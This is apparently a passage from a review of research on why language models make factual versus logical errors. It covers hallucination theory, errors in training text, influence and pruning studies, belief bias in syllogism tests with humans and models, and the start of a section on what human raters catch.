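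Another, simpler reason the theory gives no ratio of factual to logical errors is that nobody has derived the misclassification rate for logical errors. The general inequality applies to any set of errors one defines, so it would still hold if outputs containing a fallacy were counted as errors. Even with both misclassification rates, one would have to convert the results into errors per claim and per inference, because the formula treats an output with one false statement the same as an output with ten. The theory does establish that calibrated base models have an unavoidable source of factual errors, but no one has proved that ordinary, computationally easy inferences have a similar source of error.

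### Unseen statements that happen to be true

Kalai and Vempala's proof assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true, and that very few of them are. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They show that, under the same assumption, a model that gives up calibration to avoid hallucinating must essentially give up innovation too. A model that says anything new will, with high probability, sometimes hallucinate, and more training data alone won't prevent it. A separate line of theory studies algorithms that learn a language only from examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) finds that allowing these algorithms to make errors, even if the error rate must fall to zero in the long run, lets them generate from collections of languages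 that they otherwise couldn't.

The assumption is reasonable for facts about strangers' lunches but not for reasoning, because a sound argument can establish a conclusion that no one has ever written down. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that the framework has no notion of truth based on meaning. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text might produce, so a sound argument for a new conclusion doesn't make that conclusion a "fact". We therefore can't use the result to determine how often a model that reasons will make errors.

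Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, replace the assumption with a more realistic one. They describe a "frontier" of statements that the training text makes fairly likely, which lies between what the text settles and what is almost certainly false. A model that writes about the frontier will make both discoveries and errors. If each frontier statement has an even chance of being true, the model should be expected to make one discovery for every hallucination.

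They tested this by training models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. The test sets postdated the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models whose training data contained a larger share of facts stated only once made more correct predictions. Many scientific facts therefore seem to be less arbitrary than birthdays but harder to derive from rules than arithmetic, and a high singleton rate isn't purely a bad sign. The experiments measured only whether the final answers were correct, not whether the models reached them by good reasoning.

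### Experiments with the singleton rate

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) is the most direct test of the theory. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how often records were repeated. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

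For a perfectly calibrated model, the theory would predict a rise about twice as steep. But the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also grew with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not test the inequality strictly. They found that the strength of the relationship varied a good deal with model type and size and with the data, so the singleton rate predicts the direction of a change better than its magnitude.

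They then fine-tuned four small language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, the models hallucinated less when the training data had fewer singletons. The models had already been pretrained on other text, so the experiment shows what happens when a model learns new facts and is only indirect evidence about pretraining. In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues say the work "largely corroborates" the theory.

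Miao and Kearns also made models miscalibrated on purpose. In one run with the smaller T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times in the last stage of training. Hallucinations fell by about 40%, and the model recalled facts about as accurately as before. They attribute this to the repetition concentrating the model's probability on facts it had learned well, so that it generated low-confidence claims less often.

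The same treatment made the GPT-2 models hallucinate more. They improved only when the repetition came at the start of training, and then by 8–10%. These results are compatible with the theorem, which implies that a calibrated model must make errors but does not imply that a miscalibrated one will make fewer. The results do make deliberate miscalibration an unreliable remedy.

All these experiments measured factual errors. Miao and Kearns warn that too much repetition might make a model worse at learning rules, such as those for adding numbers or counting letters, but they leave the question open. If it does, a change to the training text that reduced factual errors could increase logical ones.

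## What training text contains and how models store it

The theorem about arbitrary facts assumes error-free training text, but real text contains false statements and bad arguments that a model may copy. Pretraining could also produce more factual errors than logical ones, even from error-free text, if the model stores facts in separate, easily lost parts of the network and rules of inference in shared, more robust parts.

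### Errors in human writing

*AutoData* used a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, to count false claims and invalid reasoning steps separately in web documents from a corpus that averages about 640 tokens per document. The model found an average of 0.35 false claims per document, and none in 72% of documents. The documents averaged only 1.8 reasoning steps, so about one step in five would have to be invalid for invalid steps to be as common as false claims.

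Text could therefore contain far more factual errors than logical ones even if people were equally careful about both. If a typical document makes 36 claims, the 0.35 false ones are about 1% of the total. If 1% of reasoning steps were also invalid, the text would contain roughly twenty factual errors for every logical one. A model that copied both kinds faithfully would produce them in the same ratio, but its error rate per claim would equal its error rate per reasoning step.

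The figure of 0.35 is probably too low. The researchers instructed Gemini to list only claims it was confident were wrong, and a model checking claims from memory misses many errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, planted wrong words in Japanese newspaper articles, and GPT-5.4 found only 39% of them. It did even worse on mistakes the newspaper had actually made.

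Even Wikipedia contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) randomly sampled 700 facts from the English edition, used an automatic tool to search for conflicts, and confirmed 23 by hand. By that estimate, about 3.3% of facts in the encyclopedia conflict with something else in it, give or take 1.7 percentage points. The share of false statements could be lower, because one side of a conflict may be true, or higher, because an error that every article repeats creates no conflict.

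These conflicts also affect the benchmarks that researchers use to count factual errors. AmbigQA is a set of questions that should each have a unique answer in Wikipedia, but 4.0% of its examples contradict information elsewhere in the encyclopedia. A model can therefore be marked wrong for repeating something it learned from Wikipedia.

Newspaper corrections give some idea of the kinds of factual error people make. Iwamoto and colleagues sorted 234 corrections that Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, published between 2020 and 2023. They found that 121 fixed a wrong word, 79 a wrong number, 30 a longer phrase and four a grammatical error. The largest single category was wrong names, such as Washington State for Oregon. No category covers faulty inference, though this may reflect what newspapers choose to correct more than how well journalists reason. Corrections also can't provide an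 error rate, since they include only the mistakes that someone noticed.

Models seem to make different mistakes from journalists. In 49 of the 234 corrections, the writer had confused words that sound the same but are written with different characters, given a figure the wrong number of digits ("two tons" for 20,000 tons), or used the wrong unit or period. Iwamoto and colleagues found only one such case among 620 false answers from two hallucination benchmarks. Models more often replaced a name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another. The comparison is rough, because 375 of the false answers came from a benchmark that contains deliberately induced hallucinations, but it gives little evidence that models copy people's typing errors.

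Academic papers provide a closer measure of bad reasoning. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper. People examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and found that 83.2% were real. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of the mistakes the researchers had deliberately inserted. Taken at face value, these figures imply about 6.5 real mistakes per paper (4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60).

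Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54% of the flagged mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues sorted mistakes mainly by where they appeared, so this category includes typos as well as invalid proofs, and the figure doesn't measure how common logical errors were. One paper made a factual error by stating that a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs contained 30 million. Another made a logical error in a proof about graphs, which are networks of nodes. The proof inferred that two graphs had the same end nodes because the collections of values computed from those nodes were equal, but different nodes can produce the same values. Expert authors and reviewers evidently miss some invalid steps, and models learn to reason from this kind of text.

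### Which errors a model copies

The idea that models copy errors from their training text gained much of its influence from TruthfulQA, a 2021 benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues tested models that others had already trained, so they could not vary the training text to see when a model repeats an error and when it learns to ignore it.

Krestnikov (2026) varied the training text in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of every incorrect solution the error-generating program could have written. A model that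 simply matched the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability. The largest model in these experiments, with 86 million weights, gave it 59%.

In another version, all the incorrect solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule. The model then preferred the correct solution in 49% of pairs, which is about chance. When more than half of the solutions followed the false rule, the model usually preferred the false solution. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false.

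Krestnikov obtained a similar result with facts. One experiment replaced names consistently in copies of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs did not prefer the originals.

There were exceptions. Models with fewer than 86 million weights showed no preference for correct solutions on the main set of problems, even when the errors were random. Models did favor the correct rule over one consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in each solution. The largest models tested had about 3 billion weights, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

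These results may explain why typos are so rare in model answers. A particular mistyped number seldom appears twice, so a model is unlikely to learn it, whereas superstitions recur in much the same words and fallacies in the same form. In Krestnikov's experiments, consistency made both false calculation rules and false facts easier to learn, so copying alone gives no clear reason to expect more of one kind of error than the other. If anything, fallacies might be easier to learn than false facts, because the same bad argument pattern can appear in texts about any subject, while a false date concerns a single event. Whether a model learns the fallacy would then depend on how often its training text also contains correct reasoning in similar cases.

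### Tracing answers back to documents

Another way to study what a model learns from text is to find the documents that made a particular answer more likely. Researchers use influence functions to estimate how the answer's probability would change if a document were removed and the model trained again, since actually repeating pretraining for millions of documents would take too much computation.

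Each training document pushes a model's weights in the direction that would make that document more probable. There is also a direction that would make a given answer more probable. If the two directions roughly agree, the document supports the answer. In symbols,

influence ≈ *a*<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *d*,

where *a* is the direction that favours the answer and *d* is the direction that favours the document. *H* describes the curvature of the training objective, or how sharply the model's predictions get worse as the weights move away from their trained values. The same push moves the weights further in directions where curvature is low, and the formula allows for this. For a model with billions of weights, *H* is far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it.

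*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* applied this technique to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. It ranked 5 million pretraining documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was about the name and height of the world's tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved doing arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a simple equation.

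The answer appeared in at least one of the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, answers to individual steps did appear in the sample, but in documents that were not among the most influential, so missing answers don't fully explain the low figures for reasoning.

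Documents that influenced the models' answers to one reasoning question tended to influence their answers to others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. Many of these documents demonstrated the procedure. For all 20 questions about slopes, the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model included at least one that showed how to calculate a slope, in mathematical notation or computer code. Answers to different factual questions mostly drew on different documents.

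This is good evidence for part of the sparse-fact explanation. A model seems to need particular documents to learn a fact, but can learn a procedure from many documents that use other numbers. It is much weaker evidence about why models reason badly, because the study used reasoning tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Documents that helped with slopes generally didn't help with arithmetic, so the study did not find a single set of documents that taught the models to reason.

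The sample was only a small part of the pretraining text, so the models might have relied on rare documents about reasoning that it missed. The researchers think this unlikely because the influential documents they did find were so relevant. The researchers also ignored the influence of fine-tuning. Contrary to the overall pattern, the highest-ranked documents in the larger model accounted for a somewhat greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones. The researchers suggest that a model may have to see a fact in many places to memorise it, but they say the result could also be noise.

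### Removing parts of a model

If facts and procedures come from different kinds of documents, a model might also store them differently. Researchers can test this by damaging a model and checking what it can still do.

In an early study of this kind, *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested models with 13 to 33 billion weights. They deleted more and more of the weights and recorded what share they could remove before a model lost more than 5% of its original accuracy.

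| Task | Share of weights they could delete |
|---|---|
| Answering questions from memory | 30–40% |
| Answering with a relevant passage in the prompt | 50–60% |
| Answering from a passage that contradicts the training text | 70% |
| Learning to classify lists of numbers from 32 examples | 60–70% |

Models that were small from the start showed the same pattern, so it wasn't just a side effect of deleting weights. Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights to store more independent facts, whereas a fairly small set of weights may be enough to learn from the prompt in many different tasks. This resembles the sparse-fact explanation, but none of their tasks required a model to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, which takes much more reasoning than finding an answer in a passage.

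In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed parts of a model more selectively and included tests of logic. Their method also uses curvature, but averages it over a large sample of text. A direction in the weights has high average curvature if many kinds of text depend on it, because a small change in that direction makes predictions worse across the sample. If the direction matters only for reciting one memorised passage, its average curvature is low, since the change barely affects predictions for the rest of the sample.

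The researchers edited three of the 32 layers in OLMo 2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. In parts of those layers, they kept the high-curvature directions that together accounted for 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept on selected benchmarks, with one example of each kind.

| Task | Performance kept | Example score before and after |
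|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% | True-or-false expressions: 76.4% to 81.2% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% | TriviaQA with an article: 76.0% to 72.0% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% | TriviaQA without an article: 78.0% to 64.8% |
| Arithmetic-heavy mathematics | 66–74% | School word problems: 67.5% to 44.7% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% | Historical quotations: 99.9% to 16.1% |

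The two TriviaQA scores show that similar questions became harder mainly when the model had to supply the fact itself. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on which person runs which company but changed little on countries' largest cities. Merullo and colleagues ranked types of fact by frequency using results from an earlier OLMo model with different training text, so the ranking is approximate.

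Editing could damage the model's arithmetic while leaving the rest of its reasoning intact. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The task is to find the total. The edited model repeated the original model's reasoning word for word and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260.

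### From storage to causes of error

The evidence only partly supports the idea that factual and logical errors have different causes, with models getting facts wrong because they store them in fragile ways and reasoning well because they store rules more robustly. Some evidence fits the part about facts. Rare facts were the easiest to remove, and the sparse-fact explanation predicts that a model will learn them least well. But damage can't explain the mistakes of an intact model, which has had nothing removed. Calderon and colleagues see recall as the main problem, and fragile storage might make facts harder to recall, but neither the pruning study nor the weight-editing study tested this.

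If arithmetic slips count as logical errors, then one kind of logical error behaves much like forgetting, which makes the conclusion harder to defend. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums as it memorises facts, or that it may calculate them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Either would depend on directions with low average curvature. Their results therefore mainly separate abilities that rely on specialised parts of the network from abilities that rely on widely shared ones, and this division only partly matches the one between facts and logic.

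An ability that survives damage may not have been any good to begin with. On a test of formal fallacies, which asks whether an argument is valid, the model scored 54.0% before the edit and 52.0% afterwards. It kept 96% of its score, but random guessing would get about 50%. The model had been only four percentage points better than guessing and lost half of that advantage, although a two-point change could easily be chance. On TriviaQA, which it answered from memory, the model scored 78.0% before the edit and 64.8% afterwards. Recall was more fragile, but its score was higher both before and after the edit. The percentage of performance kept therefore can't be used to compare the model's rates of logical and factual error. The raw scores don't show that the logical error rate was higher either, because the tests differ in difficulty and in how easy it is to guess.

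A mechanism that a model uses across subjects can also cause the same error in all of them. For example, a model might learn to accept arguments whose conclusions are believable. This shortcut would affect its predictions for many texts, so the directions behind it could have high average curvature and survive the edit. The model's score on a logic test would then stay the same because it would keep making the same mistakes. Krestnikov's experiments suggest that pretraining does not necessarily remove such a shortcut, since the models learned most of the consistent false rules about as readily as the correct ones. To detect this shortcut, researchers need arguments in which the believable answer differs from the logically correct one.

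## Logic tests with believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists have long tested people with valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions and invalid arguments for believable ones, and people often judge these arguments by whether they believe the conclusion. Language models have a similar bias, and some had it after pretraining alone. The bias can be large when a model answers immediately, but it mostly disappears when the model reasons step by step first.

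### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion that relate three categories. One syllogism had the premises "no cigarettes are cheap" and "some addictive things are cheap", and the conclusion "some addictive things are not cigarettes". The argument is valid and most people believe its conclusion. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid but changes the conclusion to "some cigarettes are not addictive", which is much harder to believe.

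To make an invalid argument, the researchers swapped the terms in the premises but not in the conclusion. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, it doesn't follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. But the conclusion is true, which tempts people to accept the argument.

Most students read the premises in short passages about current affairs. The researchers told them to assume the information was true and asked whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often the students said it did.

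| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

When the conclusion was unbelievable, students accepted far more valid arguments than invalid ones, so logic did affect their judgments. But when the conclusion was believable, students in the first experiment accepted invalid arguments just as often as valid ones. Belief had a larger effect on the acceptance of invalid arguments than of valid ones in all three experiments, although in the third this pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

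The later experiments ruled out some simple explanations. One group in the second experiment saw only the premises, with no passage to distract them, and showed the same bias. The bias persisted in the third experiment, even though the instructions stressed that students should say yes only if the conclusion followed from the information given. The students also did not divide clearly into logical and illogical reasoners. Each student in the third experiment judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one argument, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected the first argument, eight accepted the other.

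*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations for why belief matters more when an argument is invalid. People may check the logic only if they find the conclusion hard to believe. Or they may misunderstand logical necessity, and so accept a believable conclusion that the premises allow but don't prove. Evans and colleagues also considered whether their materials were responsible, since raters had found the "unbelievable" conclusions only mildly unbelievable.

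### The first tests on language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* was the first broad demonstration of the bias in models, and compared five models with almost a thousand people. The researchers wrote new problems so the models could not have seen the answers in training.

The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both people and models usually chose the logical answer, and believability had no detectable effect on their accuracy. Syllogisms were harder, and both people and all five models judged them more accurately when a valid conclusion was believable or an invalid one was unbelievable.

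The Wason selection task, a puzzle about testing a rule, was the hardest. Suppose four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it, but many people choose the D and the 3. Most people in the study did no better than chance. Models did better with realistic rules, such as one about passengers and passports, than with arbitrary ones, though the difference was statistically clear in only three of the five models.

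Three of the models, Chinchilla and two sizes of PaLM 2, were base models, so pretraining alone can produce the bias. A fourth, Flan-PaLM 2, was the larger PaLM 2 fine-tuned on instructions. It performed about the same as the original, so this fine-tuning did little to remove the bias. Its results don't show what preference tuning would do. The fifth model, GPT-3.5, had gone through more training, but the study had no base version to compare it with.

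Chinchilla and GPT-3.5 also made errors without believable content. When made-up words replaced the categories, the models tended to call every argument valid, whatever its form.

### Measuring the effect

Bertolazzi and colleagues measured the bias more systematically, using 1,280 syllogisms. These cover all 64 pairs of premises in traditional logic, filled in with ten sets of related terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have true conclusions and half false. The researchers asked ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 billion to 32 billion weights, whether each argument was valid. They used 896 of the syllogisms to study the models' internal workings and the other 384 to test accuracy.

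Their measure compares accuracy on true and false conclusions:

content effect = ½ × [(accuracy on valid arguments with true conclusions − accuracy on valid arguments with false conclusions) + (accuracy on invalid arguments with false conclusions − accuracy on invalid arguments with true conclusions)].

A content effect of 0 means the truth of the conclusion makes no difference on average, and 1 means the model judges by the conclusion alone. When Qwen2.5-32B answered immediately, it correctly judged 100.00% of valid arguments with true conclusions but 60.92% of those with false ones, a gap of 39.08 percentage points. For invalid arguments, it scored 98.04% when the conclusion was false and 67.50% when it was true, a gap of 30.54 points. The average gap is 34.81 points, so the content effect is 0.348.

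Applying the same formula to the 1983 experiments allows a rough comparison with people. The table shows the two gaps separately, in percentage points.

| | Gap for valid arguments | Gap for invalid arguments | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, experiment 1 | 46 | 84 | 0.65 |
| Students, experiment 2 | 24 | 53 | 0.39 |
| Students, experiment 3 | 38 | 61 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 12 | 0.42 |
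| Qwen2.5-32B | 39 | 31 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 | 6 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 12 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 | 6 | 0.06 |

The students' most common mistake was accepting an invalid argument for a conclusion they believed, while for most of these models it was rejecting a valid argument for a false conclusion. In all ten models, the gap between believable and unbelievable conclusions was at least as large for valid arguments as for invalid ones.

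This is weak evidence against the copied-error explanation, since models that copied people's judgements should make the same mistakes as people. But the students saw only a few forms of argument, and many of the invalid syllogisms in the larger set may be easy to reject. The larger PaLM 2, Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 also showed the human pattern in the earlier study.

Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect. It fell from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B (0.017 in the paper's appendix). It fell in nine of the ten models and stayed at about 0.06 in Qwen3-32B. Differences between scores this small mean little, because with 384 test arguments in four groups, changing two or three answers can move the effect by 0.014. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly warns that the measure used in a recent competition could heavily penalise accurate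 systems for what may be statistical noise.

The size of the effect also depends on the test. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated about 16,000 syllogisms for *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* and found an effect of only 5 points in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 42 points (0.42) in the other study. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because each group used its own syllogisms and scoring. Including four solved examples in the prompt increased the effect in six of the eight models that Valentino and colleagues tested. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it rose from 14 to 65 points.

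Results are more mixed for arguments about obligation and permission. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inferences such as "this is not permitted, so it is not obligatory". GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when the content fitted common sense, 87% when it was nonsense and 72% when it contradicted common sense. The paper reports that Phi-4 did better when the content contradicted common sense than when it fitted, but those two figures appear to be swapped. The other models' scores imply that there were 220 problems of each type, and no whole number of correct answers out of 220 gives the 88.0% reported for Phi-4 on content that contradicts common sense. On a second task, using syllogisms, three models did better with content that fitted common sense, one did worse and one did equally well.

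### Truth and validity inside the model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also investigated why models confuse truth with validity. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model gave its answer. For each layer, they averaged the activations for arguments that the model called valid, did the same for those it called invalid, and subtracted:

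validity direction = average activations for "valid" − average activations for "invalid".

The researchers found a truth direction in the same way, by asking the model whether individual statements were true. The validity and truth directions are both based on the model's answers, whether or not they were correct, because the aim was to find what the model treats as valid or true.

They then compared the truth and validity directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the average similarity was between 0.48 and 0.64. As controls, they compared the validity direction with one for whether a term is broader or narrower than another, and one for whether a request is harmless, and found similarities between −0.17 and 0.13. The overlap between truth and validity is therefore not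 just a result of using the same vocabulary or asking for one of two answers. It could still reflect a general sense of "correct" that applies to both true statements and valid arguments.

The directions also affect models' answers. Adding the truth direction to the activations while a model judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and subtracting it could do the reverse. The validity direction could also change judgements of truth. This cross-steering flipped more than three quarters of answers in at least one layer in nine of the ten models, and about half in the tenth, Qwen3-4B.

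Models whose truth and validity directions were more similar tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in the content effect, though the data were compatible with anything from 0.01 to 0.10. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, because the directions were about equally similar with and without chain of thought, even though chain of thought removed most of the bias. Perhaps a model relies less on whether a conclusion is believable once it has worked out the logic in writing, but the experiments did not test this.

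The researchers also reduced the bias without chain of thought. They took a model's average activations when judging validity, subtracted its average activations when judging truth, multiplied the difference by 1.5, and added the result to one layer's activations while the model judged arguments. The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3-14B. They chose the layer by comparing results across layers, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

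Reducing the bias does not necessarily reduce logical errors. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose only from 81.62% to 82.21%, because new errors on arguments where truth and validity matched nearly offset the reduction in errors where they didn't. Valentino and colleagues used a different steering method, based on the difference between activations that led to correct and biased answers. It cut Gemma 2 9B's content effect from 8.5 to 1.9 points but lowered its accuracy from 85.0% to 83.3%.

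### The untested cause

Bertolazzi and colleagues found an association between truth and validity but did not establish its cause. They conjecture that models rarely see valid arguments with false premises, but they did not test this by examining training text or training a model on different text.

The larger gap for valid arguments in their results fits the conjecture that valid arguments with false conclusions are scarce. However, a valid argument with a false conclusion always has at least one false premise, so the design can't show whether a model that rejects the argument is reacting to the conclusion or to a premise.

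Models might also take "valid" to mean "good" or "correct", as in everyday speech. The main prompt told them to say "valid" if the conclusion followed logically from the premises, which should have prevented this. But one of the alternative prompts asked about the argument's "logical soundness", and a sound argument in the strict sense must also have true premises. Most models showed similar effects with all three prompts when they answered immediately, so the wording of the question probably explains little of the bias.

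Testing the conjecture properly would require models trained on text with different proportions of valid arguments with false conclusions.

### Familiar conclusions

In an earlier test for a bias towards familiar conclusions, McKenna and colleagues replaced the premise in each premise-conclusion pair with a random one about the same people or things, so that the conclusion no longer followed. A model that used the premise should have rejected nearly all of these inferences.

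The researchers also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown. Models wrongly accepted an inference about twice as often if they had called its conclusion true (1.9 times as often for LLaMA-65B, 2.0 for PaLM-540B and 2.2 for GPT-3.5). Only GPT-3.5 had gone through RLHF, but the three models differed in many other ways, so its slightly higher ratio doesn't show that RLHF made the bias worse.

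Some answers counted as errors in this test were correct, because the random premises sometimes supported the conclusion by accident. In a manual check, 9.6% of these premises did so and 3.8% were unclear. A model's judgement that a statement is true is only indirect evidence that the statement appeared in its training text. The result therefore fits both the frequent-association explanation, in which familiarity with the statement causes the error, and the truth-validity explanation, in which the statement's truth causes it.

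Later work has exploited the bias as well as treating it as a fault. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) has models generate true alternative versions of an inference and uses their answers about these versions as extra evidence about the original.

### Human fallacies without familiar content

People also make logical errors that don't depend on whether they believe the conclusion. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could have a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack, but about 60% of people say that it does.

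The erotetic theory of reasoning explains such mistakes by supposing that people treat information as questions and answers. They take the first premise as a question with two possible answers. Sally's king seems to match the one that mentions a king, so they drop the other too soon. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023) applied the theory to GPT models. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 38 models, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from many developers.

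A computer program generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. The problems concern imaginary things, such as alchemical substances with magical properties, so common knowledge gives little help. The models had to say what followed, if anything, rather than judge a conclusion supplied by the researchers, and the prompt warned that nothing might follow. Another model translated each answer into logical notation, and software checked whether the answer followed from the premises and whether it was the predicted fallacy.

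On average, 40.6% of a model's answers were logically correct. More capable models did no better, but a larger share of their errors matched the predicted human fallacies. The rank correlation between this share and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, was 0.360 (*p* = 0.0265).

The share of a model's errors that are human fallacies can rise even as the number of fallacies falls. Suppose one model makes 200 errors, 40 of them human fallacies, and a better model makes 100 errors, 30 of them human fallacies. The share rises from 20% to 30%, but the better model commits fewer fallacies. In the actual data, Richardson and colleagues found no significant link between a model's rating and the overall proportion of its answers that were fallacies. The increase in share therefore concerns which errors models make, and it doesn't show that more capable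 models reason worse.

The correlation between models' Chatbot Arena ratings and their share of human-like errors does not establish a cause. Richardson and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have trained on more fallacious human reasoning, or that later training such as RLHF may make models reason more alike. Because Chatbot Arena ratings measure what people prefer, preference tuning might raise both the ratings and the share of human-like errors. However, the share also rose with estimated training computation in the 19 models with an available estimate.

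Reversing the order of the premises corrected between 20% and 88% of fallacies, depending on the model. The reduction was statistically significant in 27 of the 38 models. The order of premises doesn't affect whether a conclusion follows, but it affects people's reasoning too. Many of these models therefore seem able to reach the right answer but sensitive to how a problem is presented. The believability of the conclusion can't explain the difference, because both versions contained the same statements.

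### From test scores to ordinary answers

Most of these tests ask a model to judge an argument that someone else has written, and how well it does this may not predict how often it makes mistakes in its own reasoning. Richardson and colleagues did ask models to draw their own conclusions, but only from problems designed to provoke fallacies.

Truth and validity also probably conflict much more often in these tests than in ordinary writing. Qwen2.5-32B made errors on about 1% of arguments where the two agreed and 36% where they conflicted, averaged over valid and invalid arguments. If they conflicted in only 5% of the arguments it judged, its error rate would be about 2.7%, compared with 18% on the test. Judging validity by whether the conclusion is true can therefore work well most of the time, even though it does badly on a logic test.

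The newest results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. SemEval, an annual competition in language processing, included a task on content effects in 2026, but its organisers encouraged entries that used open models. The UFAL-CUNI team found a large effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on one part of the task, but their system used the language model only to help identify an argument's form, and decided whether the argument was valid by looking up that form in a table of 24 forms. Chain of thought nearly removed the effect from much smaller models, so leading models that reason at length probably show little of it on simple syllogisms. They could still show it in longer arguments, where it is harder to separate the premises from everything else the model has learned.

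Most of the models in these studies had further training after pretraining, so their results can't show how much each stage contributed to the bias. The bias also appeared in the base models, so it can arise during pretraining, but those results don't show whether preference tuning strengthens or weakens it. That may depend on the raters, who are also prone to accept bad arguments for conclusions they believe.

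## What raters and reward models notice

If preference tuning leaves in place the errors that raters miss, its effect on factual and logical errors depends on which kind raters catch more often. In principle, they should catch more invalid inferences than false statements, because careful reading can reveal an invalid inference without any research. The evidence supports this only in part. People miss most false statements that take research to find, but they also miss many errors that careful reading would reveal. No study seems to have directly compared how often people catch false statements and invalid inferences.

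### Why facts might be harder to check

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Checking a fact usually takes knowledge from outside the answer.
2. Checking an inference takes only the answer itself.
3. Raters have little time, so they seldom look anything up.
4. False statements therefore get past raters more often than bad arguments do.

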